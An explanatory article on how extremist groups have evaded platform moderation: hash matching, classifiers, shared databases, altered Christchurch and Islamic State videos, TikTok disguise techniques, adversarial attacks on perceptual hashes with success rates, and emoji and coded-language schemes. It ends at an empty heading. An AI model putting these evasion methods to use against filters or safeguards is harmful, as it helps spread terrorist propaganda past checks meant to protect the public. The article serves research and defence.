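# How extremist groups adapted to automated moderation, and what that says about the robustness of AI safeguards

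## What do automated moderation systems look for?

Automated moderation is the use of software to find content that breaks an online platform's rules and either remove it or flag it for a person to review. Large platforms depend on it because their users post so much. In *Using Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning to Identify Terrorist Content Online*, Macdonald, Mattheis and Wells cite estimates from 2023 that every minute, Facebook users share 694,000 stories and YouTube users upload more than 500 hours of video. Terrorist propaganda is a small part of this content, but governments have pressed hard for its removal. European Union law lets national authorities order a hosting company to take an item down within an hour.

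People who post extremist propaganda, including supporters of the jihadist groups Islamic State and al-Qaeda and of violent far-right movements, have worked for more than a decade to keep it online. Their efforts bear on how long an automated barrier holds when motivated people keep testing it. That question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because developers use safeguards to stop AI models from giving harmful help. Some of these safeguards use the same kind of component as content moderation.

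Moderation software finds banned posts in two basic ways. It compares a post with items moderators have already judged, or it estimates from past examples how likely the post is to break a rule.

### Matching uploads with known items

In matching, a moderator first decides that a video or picture breaks the rules. Software then computes and stores a hash of the file, a short string of digits that serves as its fingerprint. The platform computes a hash for each new upload and checks it against the stored list, so matching catches only repeats. Tarleton Gillespie, a media scholar quoted by Macdonald and colleagues, wrote in 2020 that the "overwhelming majority" of automatic identifications were copies of things a human moderator had already reviewed.

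The simplest kind of fingerprint is the exact hash. Two different files almost never share one, so a match is practically proof that the upload is the banned file, and nobody can reconstruct the picture from the hash. But any change to the file changes the hash completely, so a banned image passes if a single pixel changes colour, even though no viewer would notice the difference.

Platforms therefore rely on perceptual hashes, fingerprints that stay similar when someone slightly alters an image, video or sound. A well-documented example is PDQ, Facebook's image hash. *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), a test of the company's algorithms, outlines its steps in simplified form. The software first averages the picture down to a coarse version, which discards fine detail. It then applies a cosine transform, which describes the picture as a blend of wave patterns of light and dark, and keeps a 16-by-16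 grid of the results. Each of the 256 cells becomes one bit, set to 1 if the cell's value is above the grid's median and 0 otherwise. A slight alteration to the picture pushes only a few cells across the median, so most of the bits stay the same.

The fingerprints below are invented, and are only 64 bits long so that they are easier to follow. They are written in hexadecimal, where each character stands for four bits (A is 1010, B is 1011). To compare two fingerprints, the software counts the positions where their bits differ and reports a match if the count is no higher than a set threshold.

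| Upload | Fingerprint | Bits that differ from the banned image | Match at threshold 8 | Match at threshold 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned image | 9F3A 07C4 E15B 286D | 0 | yes | yes |
| Lightly altered copy | 9F3B 07D4 E1DB 2A6F | 5 | yes | yes |
| Harmless image, similar layout | 9728 13C6 A05A 0865 | 11 | no | yes |
| Heavily altered copy | 8D3E 4785 F359 687C | 12 | no | yes |
| Unrelated image | 5C61 32E9 8D07 74BC | 33 | no | no |

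The first group of characters ends in A for the banned image and B for the lightly altered copy, a difference of one bit. Four more bits differ elsewhere, for a total of 5. At a threshold of 8, the software catches that copy but misses the heavily altered one. Raising the threshold to 16 catches both but also flags an innocent picture. No threshold in this example catches the heavily altered copy without flagging the innocent picture, because the innocent picture is closer to the banned original than the heavily altered copy is.

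Unrelated fingerprints differ at about half their positions, as two runs of coin flips would. If a fingerprint's 64 bits behave like fair coin flips, an unrelated picture has about a 1 in 3.6 billion chance of landing within 8 bits of it. The chance of landing within 16 bits is about 1 in 26,000, which is far too high for a platform that compares every upload with hundreds of thousands of entries. Longer fingerprints can differ at more positions before false matches become common. Two random PDQ fingerprints differ at about 128 of 256 positions, and PDQ's designers regard 30 or fewer as a confident match. There was still a trade-off in the experiments of *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022), where a larger threshold improved the detection of altered images, but PDQ wrongly matched 1% of harmless ones at 0.325 of the maximum distance,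 or about 83 bits.

In some cases, no similarity threshold gives the right result. *How enforcement technology works* (2022), from Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, describes a misleading health notice, a screenshot of that notice with a computer's menu bar across the top, and a near-identical notice in which two changed words make the headline true. A moderation system should remove the screenshot and keep the corrected notice, but the corrected notice may well look more like the original than the screenshot does. A hash also doesn't capture why someone posted a clip, so a clip in a journalist's report can match exactly as it would in a recruiter's post.

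Perceptual hashes also create security risks. Macdonald and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to reconstruct an image from its hash, because the hash preserves some information about the picture. In another attack, called poisoning, the attacker makes an image with the same hash as, say, a corporate logo. Once that image enters the database, the platform blocks the logo.

### Scoring items that nobody has judged

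A new video is not on any list, so platforms check new material with a classifier, a trained model that scores how likely an item is to belong to a banned category. People first label a large set of examples, and training adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels. The model can then score posts that no moderator has seen.

The score is only a prediction. Meta says that one model predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate enforcement system determines whether to delete the post, show it to fewer people or send it to a reviewer. Facebook described a tool in 2018 that worked this way for posts that may signal support for Islamic State or al-Qaeda. It automatically removed posts with very high scores and put other high-scoring posts at the front of the queue for human review.

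Suppose a platform deletes every post that scores 0.95 or above and sends those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a human reviewer. A post that scores 0.80 would go to the reviewer. If the company lowered the deletion threshold to 0.75, the software would delete the same post without human review, even though the model had not changed. Companies set these thresholds as a matter of policy, and they change them. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would tune its filters to require "much higher confidence before taking down content" (quoted in Kayyali, *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*, 2025).

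Classifiers can catch material that hashes miss, but they are limited by the examples they are trained on. Those examples come from a particular period and can become misleading. Macdonald and colleagues cite earlier research showing that a place name can be a good sign of support for a group while the group holds the place, and a sign of opposition once the group has lost it. Researchers who collect examples by searching for known terms will miss posts whose writers avoid those terms. Classifiers also struggle to recognise irony and intention, and legal definitions of terrorist content depend on intention. For these reasons, most classification tools in this field only flag items for people to review.

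### Reviewers, reports and accounts

Human reviewers handle posts that the software misses or cannot decide on. At Meta, each reviewer works through a queue of posts. Meta's *How review teams work* explains that uncertain cases go to people with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass them to specialists. Appeals are another check, since a person whose post was removed may be able to show that it was reporting or research.

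That division of labour is shifting. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, announces a phased move to more advanced AI systems that cover the languages of 98% of people online. Its previous systems covered about 80 languages. In the same month, PYMNTS's *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams* reported that Meta plans to rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its reviewers. Staff will still set the rules and make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account.

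The other way posts come to a platform's attention is through reports from ordinary users or specialist police units, such as those set up by Britain in 2010 and the European Union in 2015. On the biggest platforms, such reports account for a small share of removals. *Gap Analysis and Recommendations for deploying technical solutions* (2021), by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps smaller platforms deal with terrorist material, states that Facebook itself found 99.6% of the content it removed in 2020 under its rules on terrorism and organised hate. Roughly 140,000 items came down only after a report. The percentage covers only content that Facebook removed, so it does not show how much went undetected. Most smaller platforms cannot search for such content at all and depend on reports.

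Platforms also remove whole accounts, often on the basis of behaviour. Unlike removing a single post, this takes away the user's followers and posting history, and it can happen before the account has shared anything banned. *Tackling terrorist content online*, by Macdonald and Staniforth, lists the age of an account, abnormal posting volume and the use of many trending hashtags as cues that software picks up easily, often without human help. Facebook has also used algorithms to trace clusters of related accounts and to detect account return, in which a banned person comes back under a new or taken-over account. Wrongly removing an account does more harm than wrongly removing a post, because the user loses every lawful post along with the suspect one.

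### The shared database

Propaganda moves between platforms, so companies share their digital fingerprints of it. The main shared database for terrorist material belongs to the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017 and which is now an independent nonprofit. GIFCT had 33 member platforms at the end of 2024. Seven more joined in 2025, including TikTok, Snap, Roblox and the AI developer Anthropic, according to GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026).

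When a member finds an item that meets the inclusion rules, it can add an exact or perceptual hash of the item to the shared pool, with labels for the type of content, the group behind it and the behaviour it shows. Other members check their content against the pool and decide for themselves what to do about a match, so a new hash does not automatically remove anything from their platforms. GIFCT says that members share no user data and that nobody can recreate the original from a hash. Research on perceptual hashes does not support such an absolute claim about recreating the original, and in its annual report GIFCT says only that doing so is "extremely difficult".

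The database held about 2.3 million hashes at the end of 2024 (GIFCT, 2025). They represented some 408,000 distinct items: 330,000 images, 78,000 videos and 200 texts from PDF files. Each item had between five and six hashes on average, presumably because near-copies and different hash formats each need an entry. About 91% of the hashes had a behaviour label, and roughly three-quarters of those labels marked the glorification of terrorist acts. Recruitment and instruction made up about 5%.

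The pool covers some extremist movements more fully than others. It began with images and videos from groups on the United Nations sanctions list for al-Qaeda and Islamic State. In 2019 GIFCT began accepting footage that attackers film or stream, and after a review in 2021 it added attackers' manifestos. Far-right material therefore entered late and largely through individual attacks, and GIFCT acknowledges a bias towards Islamist extremism in the wider counterterrorism field.

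Quality control of the hashes is limited. Members can record whether they agree with a hash and its labels, but only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback at the end of 2024, and nearly all of it was agreement. The database's usefulness is even harder to judge. When it held 200,000 hashes, the Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database* criticized GIFCT for not disclosing how much content those hashes had helped to remove. That criticism still applies, because the 2024 figures cover the database's size but not its results. Membership also has gaps, as the messaging service Telegram was not among the 24 services that GIFCT named as connected to the database or about to connect.

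### Who posts the material, and what they want

Telegram matters because Islamic State propaganda spreads from there to large public platforms. In Macdonald and Staniforth's account, official media outlets first release a video or magazine in private Telegram channels. Unofficial supporters then store copies on many file-sharing sites and publish long lists of links. Individual sympathisers post the links on the large platforms, often from accounts they expect to lose quickly. The official producers therefore seldom face those platforms' filters themselves, and the accounts that do are easy to replace.

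Far-right networks also spread across many services and run their own websites. Macdonald and Staniforth cite a study that found two European networks using eleven types of service. Of 198 websites that Tech Against Terrorism had linked to terrorists or violent extremists by early 2022, 101 were far-right and 97 jihadist. Lone attackers have broadcast their own attacks, as the gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, did in 2019.

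Extremist groups all want an audience. According to Tech Against Terrorism, terrorists look for four qualities in a platform: reach, security, ease of use and stability, meaning a fair chance that accounts and files will stay up. Few services offer all four, so groups trade one off against another. The need for an audience also limits how much they can disguise their material, since a video that evades every filter is of little use if potential recruits can't recognise it.

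Extremist groups can see whether a video they posted is still up, and they adjust their next posts in response. An adaptive attacker is someone who uses this kind of feedback to change the next attempt. Tech Against Terrorism calls the resulting changes in behaviour "adversarial shift". A system's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps working when people deliberately try to make it fail, and this can be far lower than its accuracy on ordinary posts. A classifier may sort last year's propaganda almost perfectly and still miss this year's, if its makers tested it only on posts by people who had not yet reacted to it. The removal figures that platforms publish do include posts by people trying to evade moderation, but they count only the posts that the platform eventually caught.

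## How did altered video, images and sound get past matching systems?

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook. The live broadcast drew fewer than 200 views, and the video had about 4,000 views in total before Facebook took it down. By then, a user of 8chan, an anonymous message board, had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. Facebook believes the video's wider spread began there.

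This should have been a good case for matching software, because the company held the original and had already judged it. Facebook hashed the video of the attack, according to Sonderby's *Update on New Zealand*. In the first 24 hours, its systems blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload, and the company removed about 300,000 more after they had appeared, according to Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*. So about a fifth of the copies Facebook caught that day had initially got through. The real share was higher, because the count leaves out copies it had not yet found.

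The copies that got through often differed slightly from the original video. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants. A core of committed users kept uploading versions edited to defeat detection. A much broader group altered the video unintentionally, by filming a television with a phone or recording their computer screen, or passed on a clip that a website had recut. Some of them wanted to condemn the attack. Rosen does not say how many copies came from each group, so the one-in-five figure is not a success rate for deliberate evasion.

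An edit can change a perceptual hash substantially even when it isn't meant to evade detection. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) applied ordinary edits to more than a million pictures and measured how much each edit changed the output of NeuralHash, an image hash designed by Apple. Moderate compression, which most messaging apps apply, changed only about 2% of the bits, while mirroring the picture changed 29%. Cropping the picture or adding a black border caused the largest changes. Someone who films a television does both, and usually tilts the picture as well. Facebook used different hashes, but its PDQ also depends on the coarse layout of a picture, which a border or a crop shifts.

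These changes usually left the soundtrack intact, so Facebook turned to an experimental audio-matching system that could identify a copy whose picture had changed too much for the visual hash. But uploaders could alter the sound too. Tech Transparency Project's *A Year Later, Christchurch Attack Videos Still on Facebook* (2020) describes eight clips that had apparently been on the site since shortly after the attack. Some had added music, at least one ran at a higher speed, and some looked like recordings of another screen. Two carried Facebook's warning about graphic content, so the company had apparently classed them as violent without recognising them as the banned video. Eight clips is a small number compared with the 4.5 million items Facebook said it had removed by then, but it includes only those that one watchdog group found.

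Matching systems could not have caught the live broadcast, even undisguised, because no hash of it existed yet. Only a classifier or a person could have. Rosen said that a classifier needs many thousands of examples, and that Facebook had few because such attacks are rare. Footage from shooting games also looks similar, and if the software had flagged thousands of game streams, reviewers might have missed the real attack. No one reported the video until 12 minutes after the broadcast ended. That report went into a slower queue because Facebook was then fast-tracking reports about recently ended broadcasts only when they concerned suicide.

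### Altering official propaganda by hand

Official Islamic State videos rarely go through this kind of accidental copying, because mainstream broadcasters do not show them and few outsiders share them. An altered copy was therefore probably altered on purpose. In *Exploit and Evade to Remain and Expand* (2023), Moustafa Ayad of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism, described four kinds of alteration that Islamic State supporters were using. Ayad documents the edits but not the software that missed them, so we have to infer which component each edit defeats from how matching works.

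The first method is to scribble over the group's logo. The logo is among the most constant features of a group's videos, so a classifier trained on them is likely to rely on it. Scribbling over it removes that cue and leaves the footage and speech intact. A few lines in one corner barely change the coarse layout of a frame, so a perceptual hash of a known video may well still match. Heavier marks could push it past the matching threshold. Ayad recommends training the software on scribbled videos that reviewers have already flagged, which should help for as long as new scribbles resemble the old ones.

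Supporters also place a video inside another picture, such as a photograph of a television. A hash of the whole frame can then fail to match the original, because most of the frame now shows the room around the television. A platform could look for a smaller screen within the frame and hash that area separately, but this would require more computation for every upload and create more chances of a false match. Matching the audio takes less computation and can still work, because this edit doesn't change the sound.

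Supporters also did the reverse, keeping the official sound and discarding the official picture. One video paired a reading of an Islamic State article that incited attacks on Jews with a montage of sunsets. Visual matching can't catch such a video because every frame is harmless. A platform has to match the audio, or transcribe the speech and check the text. Ayad found that videos of this kind could stay up for weeks or months.

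TikTok lets users add the sound from one video to their own, so extremist audio can spread well beyond the original post. For *The 'original sounds' of terrorist leaders*, Ayad (2024) searched the platform for the names of jihadist ideologues over three days in June 2024 and found 55 videos with a total of 1.1 million views. Another 230 videos used their soundtracks. By early July, 12 of the 55 were gone, but every video that used sound from those 12 was still up. TikTok could have used a removed video's audio to find the others, but it would have had to be careful about whom it punished, because about 28% of the people who reused the sounds showed no other sign of supporting the ideologues' groups. Many of the sounds had misleading titles, and one user had put a jihadist leader's speech over a montage of baby photos.

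The fourth kind of alteration is new branding. Supporters gave the Islamic State's weekly newsletter different logos and a new description, and Ayad found the latest issue and 14 earlier ones on Facebook with these changes. A redesigned page has a different visual hash and lacks the emblem a classifier might recognise. The words are the same, though, so software that extracts the text and compares it with known issues could still find a match. Text matching fails when supporters write new material under a borrowed name. Between February and April 2024, two Facebook pages that ISD linked to Islamic State supporters published eight video newscasts under the branding of CNN and an Al Jazeera research centre. Catching these newscasts requires someone who knows the network behind them.

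Edits may not explain why an edited video stayed online, because some undisguised material stayed online as well. Ayad found 168 public Facebook pages that shared recordings from the Islamic State's defunct radio station under the station's own name and had posted 2,538 videos. In his TikTok research, one exact copy of a video stayed online after the original was removed. Apparently there was no effective check in these cases, and the same may be true of some of the scribbled videos. Nobody outside the companies knows how many altered videos the software caught, so the ones that stayed online don't show how often alterations worked.

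### Five techniques on TikTok

*The TikTok Caliphate* (Karo, Divon and Hallinan, 2026), a more systematic study of such edits, has the same difficulty. It examined how supporters of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda communicate on TikTok. The researchers set up an anonymous account, searched in English and Arabic for people, events and symbols associated with the groups, and liked what they found so that TikTok would recommend more. Between January and July 2024, Karo bookmarked every video that explicitly supported a jihadist group, more than 300 in all. The team sorted what they saw into five techniques, several of which often appeared in the same video.

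Two of the techniques disguise material that a platform may have already identified. In what the researchers call "audio camouflage", users change the speed or pitch of jihadist chants, or give the sound an innocent title. In "blurred intent", they blur or cover a leader's face or a flag. Both look ordinary on TikTok, where many people post slowed-down pop songs, partly to avoid copyright detection. A platform could match audio despite changes in speed, but it could not treat distortion alone as suspicious.

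A third technique, bait-and-switch, puts harmless footage first. One video opened with fireworks in Washington and an American flag, then cut to a blurred picture of Osama bin Laden. Such a video can pass if the software samples only the opening, or if most of the sampled frames are harmless. The obvious defence is to check frames throughout the video, which takes more computing. In a fourth technique, "meme infiltration", supporters put their message into video game footage, cartoons and popular songs. These videos often have no official original for a hash database to match. A fifth technique used emoji codes.

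When Karo and colleagues checked their bookmarks again in October 2025, more than nine in ten of the videos were gone and only 25 were left. Moderation may have worked, but the researchers could not tell why the videos had disappeared. TikTok probably removed some after a delay, and in other cases users may have abandoned or lost their accounts and started again. A single check more than a year later also can't show whether a video lasted a day or a year. This matters because a video can reach a large audience quickly. One Islamic State video in Ayad's 2024 research drew more than 217,000 views, although it was gone within 72 hours.

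The sample also leaves out every video that TikTok blocked before anyone could see it, so the researchers make no claim about how common each technique is or how often it works. They do show that all five techniques were used in posts that had passed whatever checks TikTok made at upload. TikTok was not yet a member of GIFCT, so it may have had fewer known items to match against.

### Attacks in the laboratory

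Computer scientists can measure how often evasion works because controlled tests let them count the failures too. Their attacks are more refined than a scribble on the image. A program makes a small change to an image, computes the new hash, and keeps the change if it moves the hash further from the original. It repeats this until the two hashes no longer match, while limiting how different the image may look to a person.

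How well this works depends on what the attacker can access. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* assumed full access to NeuralHash, so the program could calculate which pixels mattered most. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) assumed an attacker who cannot see inside the hash but knows the matching threshold and can compute as many hashes as necessary. It examined proposals to scan pictures on users' phones before encryption, where an attacker might well have that access. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues, 2024) allowed at most 5,000 attempts per image. Attackers had the least access in *It's Not What It Looks Like* (Hao, Luo and colleagues, 2021). The researchers prepared images against a standard hash on their own computers, submitted them to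 commercial image search engines, and counted a success when the first page of results contained no relevant images. The most recent test, *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026), compared different levels of access on eight neural-network hashes.

| Test | System | Attacker's access | Images that evaded matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* | NeuralHash | Full | 100% |
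| Jain and colleagues | Five hashes, including PDQ | Unlimited hashes, known threshold | Over 99.9% |
| Madden and colleagues | PhotoDNA (Microsoft) | 5,000 attempts per image | Up to 92% |
| Madden and colleagues | NeuralHash | 5,000 attempts per image | Up to 28% |
| Madden and colleagues | PDQ | 5,000 attempts per image | Up to 1% |
| Hao and colleagues | TinEye and Bing | None | 100% |
| Hao and colleagues | Google image search | None | 64% |
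| Sun and colleagues | Eight neural-network hashes | Full | 98.6% on average |
| Sun and colleagues | Eight neural-network hashes | No view of the model's internals | 20.6% on average |

Madden and colleagues attribute the apparent contradiction between the two PDQ results to computing effort. With a similar limit on visible distortion, the earlier attack fooled PDQ on 73% of images, but it could take up to 8 million hash computations per image. Their own attacks, limited to 5,000, almost always failed against PDQ. They conclude that critics have exaggerated the weakness of these hashes. That conclusion is odd, because PhotoDNA failed on up to 92% of images in their study under the same limit.

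The limit is also least realistic for PDQ, the hash that did best under it, because Facebook has published PDQ's code. Anyone can compute millions of PDQ hashes on their own computer without a platform noticing. An attacker would still have to guess which hash a given platform uses and what threshold it has set. If the hash is secret, the attacker learns only whether each post stays up, so 5,000 attempts would mean 5,000 uploads and many lost accounts.

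Platforms cannot easily fix the problem by accepting looser matches. The thresholds that Jain and colleagues used for PDQ were already more than twice as loose as the one its designers recommend, and the attack still worked on every image. The researchers estimated that even the tightest of those thresholds would wrongly flag about a million pictures a day on a service the size of WhatsApp, and the loosest about 1.6 billion. Adding each altered copy to the database would not help much either, because the attack could produce many versions of one picture whose hashes were far apart.

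Sun and colleagues offer a more promising defence. Their system compares two images many times, adding a little random noise to both each time, and uses the majority result. It also makes an invisible change to a picture before publication so that later copies are harder to disguise. Together these steps cut the success rate of attackers with full knowledge from 98.6% to 11.8%, and that of attackers without access to the model's internals from 20.6% to 1.3%. But the second step helps only if the attacker starts from the protected picture. Extremist media outlets make their own videos and keep the originals, so against them a platform would have to rely mainly on the repeated comparisons. The system's mathematical guarantee also covers only very small changes to pixels, not cropping, rotation or capturing a screen with a phone.

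Neither Facebook's account of Christchurch nor the research on Islamic State supporters describes an attack like these. Some may have gone unnoticed, because a researcher would take an invisibly altered video for an ordinary copy. But supporters have little reason to make invisible changes when visibly edited videos and even exact copies stay online. The task in the experiments was also harder than the one supporters face, because the altered image had to look untouched. A supporter can post a video covered in scribbles as long as the audience still recognises it. Basic editing tools are enough for that, and they require no knowledge of the hash.

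### Propaganda with no original to match

Generative AI could change that calculation by letting people make new versions with almost no effort. In 2023, Tech Against Terrorism warned that the technology could defeat hash sharing. A shared database is efficient when thousands of people upload the same few items. If every supporter could generate a new version of an official video, moderators would have to find and hash each version separately, and most of those hashes might never match another upload.

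Evidence from 2026 supports part of this warning. ISD's *Generation 'Slop Jihad'* (2026) covers six months of research into cheap AI-made videos that celebrate jihadist violence. ISD found 150 of them on TikTok, from 71 accounts, with more than 5.4 million views. Some were cartoon versions of official Islamic State propaganda, which is close to what Tech Against Terrorism had feared. One account posted 25 of these cartoons between June and August, and they drew more than 137,000 views. The cartoons appear to get past moderation, but ISD could not establish why. The cartoon filter may change the picture so much that its perceptual hash no longer matches the original's, a classifier trained on real footage may score cartoons as harmless, or TikTok may have held no hash of the originals.

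So far, there is little evidence for the prediction that AI would overwhelm hash sharing with sheer numbers. Twenty-five cartoons in a summer is a pace that one person with an editing app can manage. In 2019, with almost no generative AI available, people produced more than 800 versions of the Christchurch video that Facebook could tell apart. However, ISD's researchers found their examples through keywords and recommendations, so they could have missed a larger operation, and no published figures show how often AI-made variants get past the shared database.

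Many of the videos raise a different difficulty because they are new, rather than altered copies of earlier material. Supporters used popular AI templates to show dead attackers dancing or in the stands at a football match. No moderator has judged such a scene before, so a matching system has nothing to compare it with. Much of the material that people now make without AI is also new. ISD's *Coordinating Through Chaos* (2026) describes Islamic State influencers who pass on official propaganda but also restate the group's ideas in simpler form for a wider audience. Propaganda without any group's branding is especially common on TikTok, according to VOX-Pol's *Analysing the Online Thugur of the Salafi-Jihadi Digital Ecosystem*. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, cites a 2025 study in which jihadist accounts on the platform used colours and styles that people do not associate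 with such groups.

Videos without a group's official branding have less authority, and the AI-made examples that ISD studied contain little ideology. Some of their makers do not support the Islamic State, but are fans of mass killers, or trolls who want attention. The group gains publicity from these videos but has little control over what their makers say in its name.

Weaker enforcement may also explain some of what researchers saw in 2026. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* (2026) reports that Islamic State supporters made new videos of dead leaders and reworked old material for other platforms, and it attributes their success to deep cuts in moderation. If that is right, the same videos might have been less successful a few years earlier. TikTok was able to act against the accounts in ISD's study of AI-made videos. Of the 71 accounts, 42 were still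 active on 2 September, and all had been removed by the time ISD published its findings six days later.

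## How well does coded language work, and what does it cost its users?

Supporters who disguise text, like those who edit videos, have to keep it recognisable to their audience. But readers can follow a sentence even when its most important word is misspelled or replaced by a picture. Extremists hide meaning in text in three main ways, and each defeats a different kind of detector.

Disguised spelling breaks up a banned word with spaces or dots, or replaces its letters with symbols that look like them. A cybersecurity expert told VOA (2020), a broadcaster funded by the US government, that Islamic State supporters got the group's name past Facebook's software by adding extra spaces. Such changes defeat a keyword filter, which looks for an exact string of characters and so has the same weakness as an exact hash. They can also confuse a classifier that learned from normally spelled text. The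 obvious remedy is to remove stray punctuation and turn look-alike symbols back into letters before checking a post.

Coded language uses words, numbers, symbols or emoji whose banned meaning insiders know. In a substitution code, an emoji or nickname replaces the banned word. A keyword filter can't find that word, even after software cleans up the text, and a classifier is likely to process the substitute according to its ordinary meaning. Once a moderator learns the code, though, software can translate the substitute back into the banned word.

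In-group references are harder to moderate because they are harmless on their own. *Extremists are Seeping Back into the Mainstream* (McDonald, 2022) describes Islamic State supporters who quote historical Islamic scholars or post a picture of a raised index finger, which stands for the oneness of God. Moderators know these signs well, but most people who quote the scholars or make the gesture have nothing to do with the group, so a detector that judges one post at a time can't use them. McDonald suggests looking for several signs on the same account and for links to other suspect accounts.

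### An emoji code for Islamic State news

The best-documented substitution code comes from Islamic State supporters who pose as independent news outlets. *The Terror Times* (Ayad, Khan and al-Tamimi, 2022) tracked 38 of these outlets across five platforms. One network used 43 emojis as code for weapons, kinds of attack, the group's enemies and a few other things that war reports need to mention. The network gave followers a table of the symbols and warned them that they would understand none of its posts without the table.

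The network used coded language only where it expected moderation. It posted official Islamic State statements word for word on Telegram, but on Facebook it used the emojis, put dots inside words such as "army", and replaced the Islamic State's insults for Iraqi soldiers with neutral terms. Another outlet even called the Islamic State "terrorist", as its enemies do.

Writing in code made the Facebook posts less useful as propaganda. With 43 symbols, the network could report that a bomb had hit a convoy, but it could not argue that anyone should join the group. People who came across a coded post by chance would have seen a row of pictures, and the table of symbols could help only those who already followed the network. To make up for this, the network put links to its Telegram channels under its Facebook posts so that interested readers could get the full version there.

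After the Islamic State attacked a prison in north-eastern Syria on 20 January 2022, the outlets briefly dropped their disguise and celebrated openly, using the group's slogans as hashtags. The network's Telegram channel gained nearly 4,000 followers in a week, a rise of about 25%. Facebook deleted the network's main page on 23 or 24 January, and the network then told followers not to post videos from the prison. This is weak evidence of how much disguise limits an outlet's audience or protects it from removal. The attack was the group's biggest since it lost its territory, so the channel would probably have grown anyway, and Facebook had already flagged the page.

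It is also unclear how much the emojis helped. The outlets' 16 Facebook pages drew about a million video views in a year, more than 20 times their number of followers, but that figure counts views of videos, not of coded posts. Ayad and colleagues did not compare how long coded and plain posts stayed up. The pages also had bland names, neutral profile pictures and ordinary news mixed in with the propaganda, any of which could have misled a moderator.

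The code's long life is more surprising. Ayad described it to POLITICO in February 2022, according to ISD's *‘Sophisticated’ tactics by online ISIS groups evade platform policies* (2022), and ISD published the whole key that September. Yet in December 2023 Ayad listed a code of 42 emojis among the supporters' current tactics. In 2026 ISD found outlets of the same type giving followers a list of 47 emojis. ISD does not say whether this is an expanded version of the old code or a new one.

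Any platform could have copied the published table into its software, so secrecy can't explain why the code lasted. Flagging single emojis would have caught too many innocent posts, since people use rockets and flames all the time, but few innocent posts combine half a dozen of these emojis with the name of an Iraqi town. The code more likely lasted because the platforms never made the effort to detect it, although no company has said so.

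### Secrecy against audience

In principle, a substitution code should not stay secret for long once it has a large audience. Its users have to teach it to their readers, and any reader might pass it on to a moderator, a researcher or a journalist. If each reader independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so, the chance that the code stayed secret would be about 90% with 100 readers, 37% with 1,000, and only 1 in 22,000 with 10,000.

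The boogaloo movement repeatedly ran into this problem in 2020. Its supporters are a loose collection of armed Americans who use "boogaloo" to mean a coming civil war, after the title of a 1984 film sequel about breakdancing. By January 2020, according to Vice's *The Boogaloo Bois Are All Over Facebook*, their Facebook groups were using sound-alike names such as "Big Luau". Some supporters then came to protests carrying rifles and wearing Hawaiian shirts, which Fortune (2020) explains as a reference to the luau, a Hawaiian feast. The code that was supposed to hide the movement now made its supporters recognizable in public.

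When moderators learned the groups' coded names, the groups chose new ones. Tech Transparency Project found that after it published a report on the boogaloo movement in April 2020, private groups replaced the known nicknames with vaguer words such as "liberty" or "[redacted]". Facebook banned hundreds of boogaloo groups and pages on 30 June. *Boogaloo, Rebranded* (2020), by ADL, a US organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, reports that within days supporters were using the names of news companies instead. They hoped that Facebook would find it awkward to act against a word as common as "CNN". One group with CNN in its name gained more than 9,000 members in a week, and then Facebook deleted it.

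Using a famous name made a simple keyword ban impractical, but it could not hide a group that thousands of people were joining, because anyone who looked inside could see what it was about. The constant changes also annoyed supporters. A widely shared post conceded that "relearning all this sucks" but told readers they had to adapt to survive. A year after the ban, ADL found that boogaloo content had resurfaced on Facebook. Facebook was even recommending groups whose names hinted at the old codes, and ADL concluded that the site's filters needed upgrading.

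The old codes also came back into use. In 2022 the Tech Transparency Project found new groups using "big igloo" and a misspelling of "boogaloo", two years after both had become common knowledge. One member wondered why Facebook's algorithms were "magically permitting it again". Vice later reported that a large network of boogaloo pages had operated for almost a year with hardly any attempt at concealment. Exposing a code makes it useless only if the platform acts on what its moderators know. When enforcement lapses, a group can return to its old code, with the advantage that everybody already understands it.

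Some far-right codes survive even though their users don't try to keep them secret. For *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online*, Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe sorted by hand the comments under a single TikTok video from January 2025. The video, which had 70 million views within days, showed Elon Musk's speech and disputed arm gesture at an event for Donald Trump's inauguration. They found numbers that stand for Nazi slogans, respelled German phrases, and emojis that refer to Nazi flags or mock ethnic groups. The best-known number is 88, which stands for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet, and guides to hate symbols explain it. Some users taught newcomers in the comments how to use the codes.

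These codes seem to serve mostly to signal membership and draw others in, rather than to keep secrets. A person who posts a number or a cartoon hand can also always deny meaning anything by it, which ADL calls plausible deniability and regards as a deliberate strategy. This can help in court as well as on the platform. Worldcrunch notes that extremists use such signals to say things that might otherwise be criminal, and reports that two researchers found more than 1,800 German-language TikTok accounts using them in three days.

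Publicity does little to weaken these codes because innocent uses of the same symbols hide them. Bellingcat, an investigative group that publishes a glossary of such symbols, warns that people use most of the emojis far more often in harmless ways, so moderators have to judge each case in context. Banning the raised-hand emoji would affect thousands of people waving hello for each neo-Nazi it caught. The TikTok comments show that such codes were in use, but not how well they worked. Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe chose one very popular video, did not report how many of its 131,000 comments were coded, and could not see comments that TikTok had already removed.

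### Can software learn the vocabulary?

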